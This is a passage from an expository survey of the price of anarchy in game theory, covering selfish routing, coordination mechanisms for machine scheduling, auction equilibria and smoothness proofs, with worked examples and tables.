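| Christodoulou and colleagues | Delays and priorities on each machine | Loads |
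| Roughgarden and colleagues | Auction format | Number of bidders, distributions of values |
| Caragiannis and Voudouris | Allocation and payment functions | Users' valuations and budgets |
| Chandan and colleagues | Agents' payoff functions | Agents, actions, resources |
| Chen and colleagues | Cost-sharing protocol | Network and the players' endpoints |

### Two roads and every level of traffic

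For most mechanisms, nobody can calculate the ratio for every induced game, but one family is simple enough to work out completely. Two roads connect the same two towns. The delay on the first road equals the amount of traffic x on it, and the delay on the second is always 1. Total traffic is r, spread over so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the delays. The rule is that drivers choose their road freely, the setting is r, and the social cost is the total delay.

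At equilibrium no driver can save time by switching roads. If r is at most 1, the first road is no slower than the second even when everybody uses it, so everybody does, and the total delay is r × r = r². If r is more than 1, one unit of traffic takes the first road and the rest takes the second. Every driver then has a delay of 1, and the total delay is r.

A planner who sends x to the first road and the rest to the second gets a total delay of x² + (r − x). An extra driver on the first road adds their own delay of x and slows everybody already there by a combined x. The planner therefore stops adding drivers when 2x reaches 1, the delay on the second road. If r is at most ½, the planner uses only the first road, and the total delay is r². If r is larger, the planner sends ½ to the first road, and the total delay is ¼ + (r − ½) = r − ¼.

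The price of anarchy of each game is therefore

- 1, if r ≤ ½;
- r²/(r − ¼), if ½ ≤ r ≤ 1;
- r/(r − ¼), if r ≥ 1.

| Traffic r | Equilibrium total | Optimal total | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 9/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7/4 | 8/7 |
| 10 | 10 | 39/4 | 40/39 |

The middle expression rises from r = ½ to r = 1, and the last one falls towards 1 as r increases further. The price of anarchy of the whole family is therefore 4/3, and only the game with r = 1 reaches it. That game is a classic example that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920.

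The peak comes exactly where drivers begin to use the second road, which illustrates a general result. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, study networks with one origin, one destination and delays of the form ax + b. They call a level of traffic a breakpoint if the set of quickest routes at equilibrium changes there. Between two consecutive breakpoints the ratio is either monotone or falls and then rises, so its maximum can only occur at a breakpoint. An analyst can therefore find the worst level of traffic by checking only finitely many values of r, although their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

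The planner starts to use the second road at r = ½, half the level at which the drivers do. The same factor of two holds for all delays of the form ax + b, because an extra driver adds 2ax + b to the total delay, which is the delay the road would have with twice the traffic. So the planner's routing of r units is the equilibrium routing of 2r units, halved. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove the corresponding results for many origins and destinations at once. The traffic is then a list of demands, the breakpoints become boundaries between regions of demand, and the ratio in each region is largest on its boundary.

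### Larger networks are no worse

A real road map has far more routes than this, and drivers with different destinations get in each other's way. Roughgarden and Tardos had already proved that the worst case over all networks is still 4/3 when delays have the form ax + b. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, extended this result to other kinds of delay and showed that two parallel roads are usually enough to produce the worst case.

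He starts from a class of permitted delay functions, picks one of them, ℓ, and a level of traffic r, and places beside that road another with a constant delay of ℓ(r). At equilibrium everybody can take the first road, for a total of r·ℓ(r). The planner leaves only a fraction λ of the traffic there, chosen so that an extra driver on the first road would add exactly ℓ(r) to the total. If μ = ℓ(λr)/ℓ(r) is the delay on the relieved road relative to its old delay, the ratio of the two totals is

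1 / (λμ + 1 − λ).

With ℓ(x) = x, both λ and μ are ½, and the ratio is 4/3. Roughgarden calls the supremum of this ratio, over all r and all functions in the class, the anarchy value α of the class.

He then proves that no network with delays from this class can have a ratio above α. The argument works link by link. Let f be the equilibrium traffic on a link and f* the planner's traffic. Assume that the total delay on a link, x·ℓ(x), is a convex function of its traffic, so that its graph lies above each of its tangents. The tangent at λf has slope ℓ(f), by the choice of λ, and therefore

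f*·ℓ(f*) ≥ λf·ℓ(λf) + (f* − λf)·ℓ(f) = (λμ + 1 − λ)·f·ℓ(f) + (f* − f)·ℓ(f).

Summed over all links, the first term on the right is at least the equilibrium total divided by α, because λμ + 1 − λ is never below 1/α. The sum of the second term cannot be negative, because if the delays were fixed at their equilibrium levels, every driver would already be on a quickest route and no other routing could have a lower total. The planner's total is therefore at least the equilibrium total divided by α. The proof does not depend on the shape of the network or the number of destinations.

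So if the class includes constant delays, its price of anarchy can be calculated from two-road networks alone. Roughgarden uses this to calculate the price of anarchy for polynomial delays with nonnegative coefficients. For each degree p, the worst case has one road with delay 1 and another with delay xᵖ.

| Highest power of traffic in the delay | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.626 |
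| 3 | 1.896 |
| 10 | about 3.5 |
| p, for large p | grows in proportion to p / ln p |

Steep delays therefore do the damage, and complicated maps do not add to it.

If the class has no constant functions, two roads may not be enough. Roughgarden instead uses many parallel roads with the same starting delay. Each carries so little traffic that its delay barely rises, so together they behave like one road with a constant delay. Even parallel roads fail if every link has delay 1 + x, because traffic splits evenly across them, which is optimal, and the ratio is always 1. But a route made of k such links in a row has delay k(1 + x), and networks of routes with different lengths can have ratios arbitrarily close to 4/3.

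The theorem also assumes that each player controls a negligible share of the traffic and that the social cost is the total delay. Roughgarden notes that when each player carries a noticeable share, general networks can be worse than parallel links. If the social cost is the longest delay instead, the worst case grows with the size of the network. His result therefore does not carry over to the model of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, in which players are large and the social cost depends on the busiest link.

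### Which optimum to divide by

The optimum in PA(c) is that of the original system, which matters in the two-road example. Suppose the designer closes the first road. Every driver takes the second, and the total delay is r. This is the best possible with only that road open, so relative to its own optimum the closure has a price of anarchy of 1 at every level of traffic. But the original system allows much less delay when traffic is light. With r = 0.1, the total delay is 0.1 and the original optimum is 0.01, a ratio of 10, and the ratio grows without limit as r approaches 0.

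If both roads become ten times slower, every driver's trip takes ten times as long, but the worst-case ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the slowed system's own optimum is still 4/3. Relative to the original optimum, the worst-case ratio is 40/3.

*Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting* (Kashaev, 2025) uses both benchmarks for games in which jobs choose machines and the social cost is the weighted sum of their finishing times. Once the jobs have chosen, the best order on each machine is Smith's Rule, which takes them by length divided by weight, smallest first. A policy called Rand instead orders the jobs at random, with a bias towards this order. Kashaev calls the comparison with the optimum under Smith's Rule the "coordination ratio" and proves an upper bound of 32/15 ≈ 2.133 on it. The comparison with the best assignment under Rand itself is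 the "price of anarchy of the game", and its upper bound is 2.

The price of anarchy of a game can differ from the coordination ratio even with one machine and two jobs of equal weight, with lengths 1 and 3. Smith's Rule runs the short job first, so the jobs finish at times 1 and 4, which sum to 5. Rand runs the short job first with probability ¾. Otherwise the jobs finish at times 3 and 4, so the expected sum is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 7 = 5.5. The jobs have no other machine to choose, so the price of anarchy of the game is 1. The coordination ratio is 5.5/5 = 1.1, and the extra 10% comes entirely from the random order.

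Kashaev's second ratio is useful for isolating the effect of selfish choices, but a designer choosing between policies needs the first, because the second measures each policy against a different benchmark. The formula PA(c) matches Kashaev's coordination ratio. This term is unfortunate because "coordination ratio" is also the old name for the price of anarchy of a single game.

### Games without an equilibrium

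PA(c) takes a supremum over equilibria, which makes no sense if a game has none. Christodoulou and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing randomised strategies, since every finite game then has a Nash equilibrium. Many other results concern only pure equilibria and so require a convention for games that have none.

Roughgarden's slides on cost-sharing protocols, *Optimal Protocol Design in Networks with Selfish Users*, set the price of anarchy to infinity if no equilibrium exists, while *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) sets it to 1. A rule that never induced a game with a pure equilibrium would therefore have the worst possible price of anarchy under the first convention and the best possible under the second. The second convention does no harm for the market mechanism that Babaioff and colleagues study, because they prove that suitable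 equilibria exist for the valuations in their main theorem.

The safer course is to consider only rules that always produce an equilibrium. Roughgarden requires this of cost-sharing protocols, and Chandan and colleagues rely on a similar property of their games. The usual proof uses a potential function, which assigns each outcome a number that changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that player alone switches. At an outcome where the potential is lowest, no player can reduce their cost by switching alone, so it is an equilibrium. For the equal split, a link with cost C and k users contributes C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) to the potential. The kth user to join adds C/k, which is exactly what that player pays.

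The definition has a similar gap when the optimal cost is zero. Roughgarden and Tardos treat 0/0 as 1 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinity, while Wang and colleagues assume that the optimal cost is positive.

### Which games and which equilibria count

A price of anarchy is incomplete unless the family of games it covers is stated. For the same two roads and the same driver behaviour, it is 4/3 if the traffic r can take any value, 9/8 if r never exceeds ¾, and 8/7 if r never falls below 2.

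The worst case also depends on what the designer knows. An oblivious cost-sharing protocol must work on every network, while a resource-aware protocol is designed for a known network. *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* (2020) argues that this knowledge is realistic for systems whose structure rarely changes, since the designer needs to update the protocol only when the structure changes. Because the protocol can depend on the network, the worst case is no longer taken over all networks. A bound for a resource-aware protocol on one network is therefore not directly comparable to a bound for an oblivious protocol on all networks.

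The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria are counted. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Babaioff and colleagues consider two bidders with values 1 and ε. If the first bids 0 and the second bids 10, the second wins and pays nothing, and the first could win only by paying 10. This is a Nash equilibrium with welfare ε, while the best possible welfare is 1, so the ratio is 1/ε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the price of anarchy of the format is infinite.

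They call this a "bullying" equilibrium. It relies on the second bidder making a bid that would lose them a lot of money if the first bid seriously. To exclude such threats, they limit what a player risks paying to 1 + γ times the value of what the player receives, and include γ in the notation. With one item, this means that nobody bids more than 1 + γ times their value. To keep out a rival who values the item at v, the winner must bid at least v, so the winner's value is at least v/(1 + γ), and the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is at most 1 + γ. If nobody overbids, γ is 0 and every equilibrium is optimal. If bidders may bid up to twice their value, half the welfare can be lost.

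## Why a bound on the mechanism says more than a bound on one game

The formula for PA(c) takes a supremum over every list of loads and every equilibrium, so the single inequality PA(c) ≤ ρ stands for a long list of them:

sc(w; c; E) ≤ ρ · opt(w), for every w and every E in Ne(w; c).

A bound on one game covers only the lines for one w.

### What passes down and what passes up

A bound on the mechanism is a bound on every game it can induce. The bound of 3/2 for two identical links therefore holds for loads of 3 and 1, and for any other loads, without a new proof. It also holds for any smaller family of games, such as those with exactly five agents, because the original bound already covers them.

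Chandan and colleagues use this fact when a designer does not know exactly which problem the agents will face. One of their mechanisms guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal welfare in every system where each extra agent at a resource adds no more value than the one before. This is a price of anarchy of about 1.58. The guarantee covers assigning vehicles to targets without a separate proof, because if each vehicle succeeds with the same probability, a second vehicle sent to a target adds less than the first. A mechanism tuned to the vehicle problem alone can do better, but Chandan and colleagues computed the difference and found it small for every success probability. They do not prove that it would also be small for other subfamilies.

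An upper bound also survives averaging. Suppose chance picks the loads, with probability P(w) for each list w, and the players see the loads before they choose. If they then reach some equilibrium E(w), multiplying each inequality by P(w) and adding up gives

Σ P(w)·sc(w; c; E(w)) ≤ ρ · Σ P(w)·opt(w).

This holds even if nobody knows P. For example, suppose two agents share two identical links, and each always picks a link by tossing a coin. Their loads are 1 and 1 on half of all days and 3 and 1 on the other half. The average cost is (1.5 + 3.5)/2 = 2.5 and the average optimum is 2, so the ratio is 1.25, which is below 3/2, as the bound requires.

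A mechanism can do well on average over its games and still do badly in some of them, because a large proportional loss in a game with little at stake hardly affects the average.

The averaging argument also needs players who know which game they are in. When two bidders in a first-price auction know each other's values, every Nash equilibrium gives the item to the bidder who values it more, so any mixture of such games has a ratio of 1. If the values are private, with one drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2, the auction loses just under 2%. The auction with private values is not a mixture of the games with known values, so a bound for known values does not automatically cover it.

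A lower bound for one game also holds for every family that contains it. For example, two agents with a load of 1 each can reach an equilibrium 50% worse than the optimum, so any family that includes their game has a price of anarchy of at least 3/2. One bad equilibrium is enough to prove a lower bound, whereas an upper bound needs an argument that covers every game in the family.

A good ratio in one game does not imply a good ratio for the whole mechanism. For example, a single agent on two identical links always attains the optimum, but this does not show that two agents will. A ratio of exactly 1 in a complicated game is no better as evidence about the mechanism's other games, although it can look more impressive.

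The bound for one game may still be smaller than the mechanism's bound of 3/2, like the 7/6 for loads of 3 and 1. Neither bound then implies the other, because 3/2 is too weak to give 7/6 for this game, and the 7/6 bound covers only this game. If the two numbers are the same, the bound on the mechanism implies the bound on the game, but not the reverse.

### A designer who knows the game

Choosing a mechanism is easy if the designer knows the only game that will be played. Suppose players 1 and 2 own jobs of size 3, and players 3, 4 and 5 own jobs of size 2. The designer can have machine 1 process the jobs of players 1 and 2 normally and hold any other job until time 1,000. Machine 2 does the same for players 3, 4 and 5. Every player finishes by time 6 on the intended machine and no earlier than time 1,000 on the other. The only equilibrium is therefore the optimum, and the price of anarchy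 of this game is 1. The rule also meets the requirement that each machine's schedule depend only on its own jobs.

If the same five players instead bring jobs of 10, 10, 1, 1 and 1, the rule still sends both large jobs to machine 1, which finishes at time 20. A planner could finish at time 12. The ratio is 5/3, which is worse than any ratio the ordinary load-sharing rule can produce on two machines. A designer who knew these loads beforehand would have named different players in the rule.

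It is easy, then, to show that for each game some rule works. The hard task is to find one rule that works for all games. In symbols, write PA(w; c) for the price of anarchy of the game that c induces on loads w. The two quantities are

sup over w of inf over c of PA(w; c), and inf over c of sup over w of PA(w; c).

On two machines, the quantity on the left is 1, by the trick with the names. The quantity on the right is the price of anarchy of the coordination model. Its order matches the order of events, since the designer chooses the mechanism before the loads appear.

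Road traffic shows the same contrast. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, note that the designer can achieve a ratio of 1 if they know the amount of traffic, or if each road's delay may depend on the traffic everywhere. They study the harder case, in which the designer first changes each road's delay function and an adversary then picks the traffic. One such change is a cap, which keeps a road's delay unchanged up to some threshold of traffic and makes it infinite above that.

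On the two roads with delays x and 1, a cap of ½ on the first road gives a ratio of 1 at every level of traffic, because the planner never sends more than ½ down it. But if the delay on the second road is 1 + y, where y is the traffic on it, the planner sends more traffic down both roads as the total r grows, so the best cap depends on r. At r = 2, the planner sends 1.25 down the first road and 0.75 down the second, and a cap of 1.25 on the first road enforces this split.

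| Traffic r | Optimal total delay | Equilibrium without a cap | Equilibrium with a cap of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 (ratio 1.14) | 1 (ratio 1.14) |
| 2 | 2.875 | 3 (ratio 1.04) | 2.875 (ratio 1) |
| 10 | 54.875 | 55 (ratio 1.002) | 86.875 (ratio 1.58) |

The cap removes a loss of 4% in the game it was designed for, but with ten units of traffic it pushes 8.75 of them onto the second road. Over all levels of traffic, the price of anarchy of these two roads is 8/7 without the cap, while with the cap the ratio approaches 2 as traffic grows.

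The loss can be much worse than a factor of 2. In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026), the designer has a forecast of who will take part, and the forecast may be wrong. One example has three resources. X and Y each cost a user as many units as that resource has users, and Z costs a tiny amount ε. Player 1 can use X or Y. Player 2 can use either Y alone or X and Z together. Player 3 can use only Z. The forecast is that players 1 and 2 will take part, and the social cost is the sum of the players' costs.

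The optimum puts player 1 on X and player 2 on Y, for a total of 2. Another equilibrium puts player 1 on Y and player 2 on X and Z. Player 2's cost is then 1 + ε and would be 2 after moving to Y, so nobody moves, and the total is 2 + ε. The designer, who can only raise costs, may want to eliminate this slightly wasteful equilibrium. Raising the cost of X or Y for a single user would also raise the cost of the optimum, so the only option is to make Z cost more than 1, so that player 2 prefers Y.

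If the forecast is wrong and only player 3 comes, that player pays more than 1 for something that should cost ε. With ε = 0.001, the designer has lowered the price of anarchy in one game from 1.0005 to 1 and raised it in another from 1 to over 1,000. Allowing a price of anarchy slightly above 1 under the forecast reduces this worst case only gradually. For a similar game, the same paper proves that any rule with a price of anarchy of at most 1.1 under the forecast must have a ratio of at least 4 under some other turnout.

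A rule tuned to one game may also fail in nearly identical games. Another example has two groups of drivers, each forecast at ½ unit of traffic. Roads P and Q each have a delay equal to their traffic. Everyone in group 1 must take P and then either Q or a private road with delay 1. Everyone in group 2 must take Q and then either P or another private road with delay 1. At the optimum, everyone uses the private roads and waits 1.5. If left alone, everyone takes both P and Q and waits 2, so the ratio is 4/3.

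To make the optimum an equilibrium, the designer has to raise the delay on P to at least 1 as soon as its traffic exceeds ½, or drivers in group 2 would leave their private road for P. The same is true of Q. If both groups turn out to be 1% larger than forecast, both P and Q carry more than ½ whatever the drivers do, so each has a delay of at least 1 and everybody waits at least 2. The ratio is back to about 1.33. This holds for every rule that makes the optimum an equilibrium at the forecast, provided that delays never fall as traffic rises.

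### Two scheduling rules that each win a game

In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues examine two rules for two identical machines that each run jobs one after another. A job now waits only for the jobs ahead of it, and its cost is its own finishing time. The social cost is the time when the last job finishes.

- **Rule A** serves the largest job first on both machines, with ties broken by player number. Each machine also releases its jobs a tiny bit late, by slightly different amounts, so that no job is ever indifferent between the machines.
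- **Rule B** serves the smallest job first on one machine and the largest first on the other.

The first example has jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for which the optimum is 6. Under rule A, a job never waits for a smaller one, so we can find the equilibrium by going through the jobs from largest to smallest. The table uses the tiny delays only to break ties, and assumes they are shorter on machine 1.

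| Job | Finishing time on machine 1 | Finishing time on machine 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Machine 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Machine 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Machine 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | Machine 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | Machine 1 |

No later row can change an earlier one, so this is the only equilibrium. The last job finishes at 7, and the ratio is 7/6.

Rule B also breaks ties by player number. We label the jobs 2a, 2b, 2c, 3a and 3b, from smallest to largest. The smallest-first machine processes them in this order, and the largest-first machine processes them in reverse.

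1. Job 3b finishes at time 3 on the largest-first machine, whoever else is there. It could do as well on the smallest-first machine only if all the other jobs stayed away, but then 2a would be last in a long queue and would move. So 3b picks the largest-first machine.
2. Job 2a finishes at 2 on the smallest-first machine, and at 5 or later behind 3b.
3. Job 2b finishes at 4 on the smallest-first machine, and at 5 or later on the other.
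4. Job 3a finishes at 6 behind 3b. On the smallest-first machine it would wait for both 2a and 2b and finish at 7 or later.
5. Job 2c finishes at 6 behind the other 2s, and at 8 behind the two 3s.

Both machines finish at 6, which is optimal, so rule B wins this game.

The other set of jobs has sizes 2 + ε, 2, 1 and 1 − ε, where ε is small. They total 6, and the optimum of 3 pairs 2 + ε with 1 − ε. Rule A finds this pairing, as long as its delays are much smaller than ε:

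| Job | Finishing time on machine 1 | Finishing time on machine 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + ε | 2 + ε | 2 + ε | Machine 1 |
| 2 | 4 + ε | 2 | Machine 2 |
| 1 | 3 + ε | 3 | Machine 2 |
| 1 − ε | 3 | 4 − ε | Machine 1 |

Under rule B, the job of 2 + ε takes the largest-first machine and the job of 1 − ε takes the smallest-first machine, for the same reasons as 3b and 2a. The job of 1 would finish at 2 − ε on the smallest-first machine and at 3 + ε or later on the other, so it picks the former. The job of 2 would finish at (1 − ε) + 1 + 2 = 4 − ε behind the two small jobs and at 4 + ε behind the large one, so it also picks the smallest-first machine. There are then three jobs there and one on the other machine.

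| Jobs | Optimum | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 + ε, 2, 1, 1 − ε | 3 | 3 | 4 − ε |

A designer would choose B after testing both rules on the five jobs, but A after testing them on the four jobs. Testing more games would not settle which rule to choose, since each could still do better in some of them. With three jobs or fewer, both rules always reach the optimum.

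The two rules can be compared over the whole family of games. Letting ε shrink in the four-job example shows that rule B's price of anarchy is at least 4/3, while the next theorem shows that rule A's is 7/6, apart from the tiny delays. One bad game is enough to establish the bound for B, but the bound for A needs a proof that covers all possible loads. This comparison doesn't require B's exact price of anarchy, which Christodoulou and colleagues do not give. Without it, though, B can't be ranked against the original load-sharing rule, whose price of anarchy is 3/2, because B's could be higher or lower.

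### The bound for largest-first on any number of machines

On m machines, rule A has a price of anarchy of 4/3 − 1/(3m), again apart from the delays. The proof shows that the players unintentionally carry out the largest-first heuristic, then applies Graham's theorem about that heuristic's approximation ratio.

The delays matter more than their size suggests. Suppose two players each have a job of size 1 and the two machines are exactly alike. Player 1 goes first on both and finishes at time 1 on either, so it is optimal to choose each with probability 1/2. Player 2 then expects to finish at time 1.5 on either machine, so the same choice is optimal for player 2. The last job finishes at time 1.5 in expectation, compared with an optimum of 1, so the ratio is 3/2. With more machines, the ratio grows as in the balls-into-bins game.

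To prevent this, Christodoulou and colleagues make every machine release its jobs at times ending in its own digit. If there are nine machines and a job is due to finish on machine 8 at time 1.362, the machine releases it at 1.368. The delay adds at most a fraction δ to any finishing time, and the designer can make δ as small as desired.

Now no job can finish at the same time on two machines. The largest job never waits, so it has a single best machine whatever the others do. Given that, the next job also has a single best machine, and so on down the list. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which the jobs, from largest to smallest, each join the machine with the least load so far. This is Graham's heuristic, so the mechanism's price of anarchy equals the heuristic's approximation ratio.

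Della Croce and Scatamacchia (2018), in *Longest Processing Time rule for identical parallel machines revisited*, list two facts that together give the theorem. One bounds the finishing time in terms of the size of the last job to finish, and the other is that the heuristic is optimal if this job is larger than a third of the optimum. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) argues from a smallest counterexample, but a direct proof is short.

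Let p be the size of the job that finishes last, T its finishing time, and W the total load. Delete every job that comes after it in the order. This leaves T unchanged and cannot raise the optimum, so it is enough to prove the bound for the jobs that remain, of which this one is the smallest. It joined the machine with the least load, which was at most the average, (W − p)/m. Hence

T ≤ (W − p)/m + p = W/m + (1 − 1/m)·p ≤ opt + (1 − 1/m)·p,

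since no planner can do better than an even split. If p ≤ opt/3, then

T ≤ (1 + 1/3 − 1/(3m))·opt = (4/3 − 1/(3m))·opt.

That leaves the case p > opt/3, in which T cannot exceed opt. Suppose it did. Then the last job would have finished after opt on any machine, so no machine was empty when it chose. Let h be the number of machines that held exactly one job at that moment. Each of those h jobs is too large to share a machine with the last job and still finish by opt. Because the last job is the smallest, any schedule that finishes by opt must give each of the h jobs its own machine.

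The other m − h machines held at least two jobs each. With the last job, that makes at least 2(m − h) + 1 jobs, which the planner has to fit onto m − h machines. One of these machines would need to take at least three jobs, each larger than opt/3, and would finish after opt. This is a contradiction, so T ≤ opt.

The bound is the best possible for this rule. Graham's example, with three jobs of size m and two of each size from m + 1 to 2m − 1, attains it.

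| Machines | Jobs | Optimum | Largest first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 11 | 1.222 |
| 4 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 15 | 1.250 |

The ratio stays below 4/3 for any number of machines, whereas under the original load-sharing rule it grows without limit as the number of machines increases. If the machines have different speeds, the heuristic's exact ratio is not known, but Christodoulou and colleagues cite bounds showing that the mechanism's price of anarchy is between 1.54 and about 1.58.

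### Where the stronger statement stops

A bound on a mechanism applies to a game only if the rule, the measure of social cost and the kind of equilibrium stay the same. Even a small change to the rule can invalidate the bound. Rule A's price of anarchy on two machines is at most 7/6, but removing the rule's delays raises it to at least 3/2, as the example of the two players who toss coins shows.

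The measure of social cost matters even when the players' behaviour does not change. Take two jobs of size 100 and twenty of size 1. Under rule A, each machine runs one large job and then ten small ones, and both machines finish at 110, which is optimal if the social cost is the time the last job finishes. If the social cost is instead the sum of all finishing times, rule A gives 2,310, because every small job waits for a large one. Running the small jobs first gives 330, so the ratio is 7. It would be higher if the large jobs were larger.

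A bound for one kind of equilibrium extends to any narrower kind, just as a bound for a family of games extends to any subfamily, but it does not necessarily extend to a wider kind. When Alice and Bob know that their values are 1 and 2, every Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction is optimal, yet the coarse correlated equilibrium in which Alice sometimes wins has a ratio of 2/1.96, or about 1.02. Rule A's bound does extend to coarse correlated equilibria. The largest job has one machine that is always strictly best for it, so even a coarse correlated equilibrium must put it there, and the argument continues down the list as before.

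Finally, an upper bound over a family does not show what usually happens in it. On two machines, the largest-first heuristic can reach 7/6 only with exactly five jobs, ignoring any too small to matter. Della Croce and Scatamacchia report that it generally performs much better in practice than its worst case, especially with many jobs. Part of the explanation is that, if the machine that finishes last has k jobs, with k at least 3, the ratio on two machines is at most 1 + 1/(2k), which is 1.05 for ten jobs. A designer who expects hundreds of small jobs would therefore learn little from 7/6 about the likely loss, although no list of loads could exceed that bound.

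## Proving one bound for every induced game

Christodoulou and colleagues could bound the price of anarchy of the largest-first scheduling rule because each game it induces has only one equilibrium, which they could find. Most mechanisms do not allow this. In a first-price auction, for example, the equations for the equilibrium bids have no closed-form solution in most of the induced games. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives this difficulty as the reason to bound how bad the equilibria can get without first describing them.

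A single bound can cover every induced game because no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium. An analyst can therefore choose one simple deviation for each player and work out the payoff from it. At any equilibrium, each player must already earn at least that much.

### Bidding half of one's value

In the first-price auction, a convenient deviation is to bid half of one's value. Suppose bidder i values the item at vᵢ, and let p be the highest bid at the equilibrium. If a bid of vᵢ/2 would win, it earns vᵢ − vᵢ/2 = vᵢ/2. If it would lose, it earns nothing, but then somebody else is bidding at least vᵢ/2, so p ≥ vᵢ/2. In both cases

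payoff from bidding vᵢ/2 ≥ vᵢ/2 − p.

For example, a bidder with a value of 10 would deviate to a bid of 5. If the highest bid comes from a rival and is 3, the deviation earns 5, while the inequality guarantees only 2. If the rival's bid is 7 instead, the deviation earns 0, and the inequality guarantees only −2. The inequality is loose in both cases, but it holds whatever the others bid.

Now add up what the bidders would earn if each of them, separately, made this deviation while the others kept their bids. Use the inequality for the bidder with the highest value. For everyone else, use the fact that bidding half of one's value never loses money. If opt(v) is the highest value, then

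sum of deviation payoffs ≥ ½·opt(v) − p.

This holds for every combination of values and bids, so it also holds on average. At a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's expected payoff is at least what the deviation would earn, and therefore

E[sum of equilibrium payoffs] ≥ ½·E[opt] − E[p].

The winner pays p to the seller, so welfare is the sum of the bidders' payoffs plus p. Adding E[p] to both sides gives

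E[welfare] ≥ ½·E[opt].

Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium therefore reaches at least half of the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy of the first-price auction is at most 2. Roughgarden and colleagues use this proof to introduce the method. The price cancels in the proof because welfare is protected in both cases. If the price is low, the bidder with the highest value could have won with a low bid and so must already have high utility. If it is high, the seller collects a lot of revenue, which counts as welfare.

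### A better deviation

A bid of exactly half the bidder's value is easy to beat by a small margin. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) uses a random bid instead. A bidder with value v draws a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − x). The total probability is 1 because the integral of the density from 0 to x is ln(v/(v − x)), which equals 1 at x = (1 − 1/e)v.

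A winning bid of x earns v − x, and its density is 1/(v − x), so every bid in the range contributes equally to the expected payoff. If the highest rival bid is p, only bids above p win, and the expected payoff is

∫ (v − x)·1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

with the integral running from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p lies above the range, the payoff is 0, which is more than the formula gives. The rest of the proof is the same as before, with 1 − 1/e in place of ½. Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium therefore reaches at least 63% of the optimal welfare, which is a price of anarchy of at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

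The table compares the two deviations for a bidder with a value of 1 who loses ties. Each entry is the bidder's expected payoff plus the highest rival bid, and the smallest entry in each column is the share of welfare that column's deviation guarantees.

| Highest rival bid | Bidding ½ | Random bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
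| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fixed bid does better than it has to against 0.25 and worse against 0 and 0.50. The random bid spreads the advantage evenly.

### Smooth games

Many older proofs about traffic and scheduling have the same structure, and Roughgarden turned it into a definition. Take a game with costs whose social cost C is the sum of the players' costs. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

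Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

Each term on the left is player i's cost if they alone switch to their part of s* while everybody else stays at s. The inequality limits how much the other players can raise these costs.

If s is a pure Nash equilibrium, s* is the optimum and μ < 1, the bound takes one line:

C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The first inequality holds because no player gains by switching, and the second follows from smoothness. Moving μ·C(s) to the left side and dividing by 1 − μ shows that the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

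Congestion games with affine delays are a good test. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are at least zero. Suppose a resource has z users in s and y users in s*. If one player switches to it alone, it has at most z + 1 users. There are y players whose part of s* contains it, so it adds at most y(a(z + 1) + b) to the left-hand side. To prove smoothness with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, it is enough to show that

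y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·z²

for all whole numbers y and z, because the terms with b satisfy the bound anyway.

- If y = 0, the left-hand side is 0.
- If y = 1, the right-hand side exceeds the left by (z − 1)(z − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number z.
- If y is 2 or more, the difference is smallest at z = 3y/2, where it equals (11/12)y² − y, which is positive.

These games are therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so their price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The case y = 1 would fail if z could be 1.5, so the proof depends on players being indivisible.

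A three-player game reaches 5/2. It has six resources, g₁, g₂, g₃, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the cost of a resource to each of its users equals the number of players using it.

| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁, h₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | g₂, h₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
| 3 | g₃, h₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

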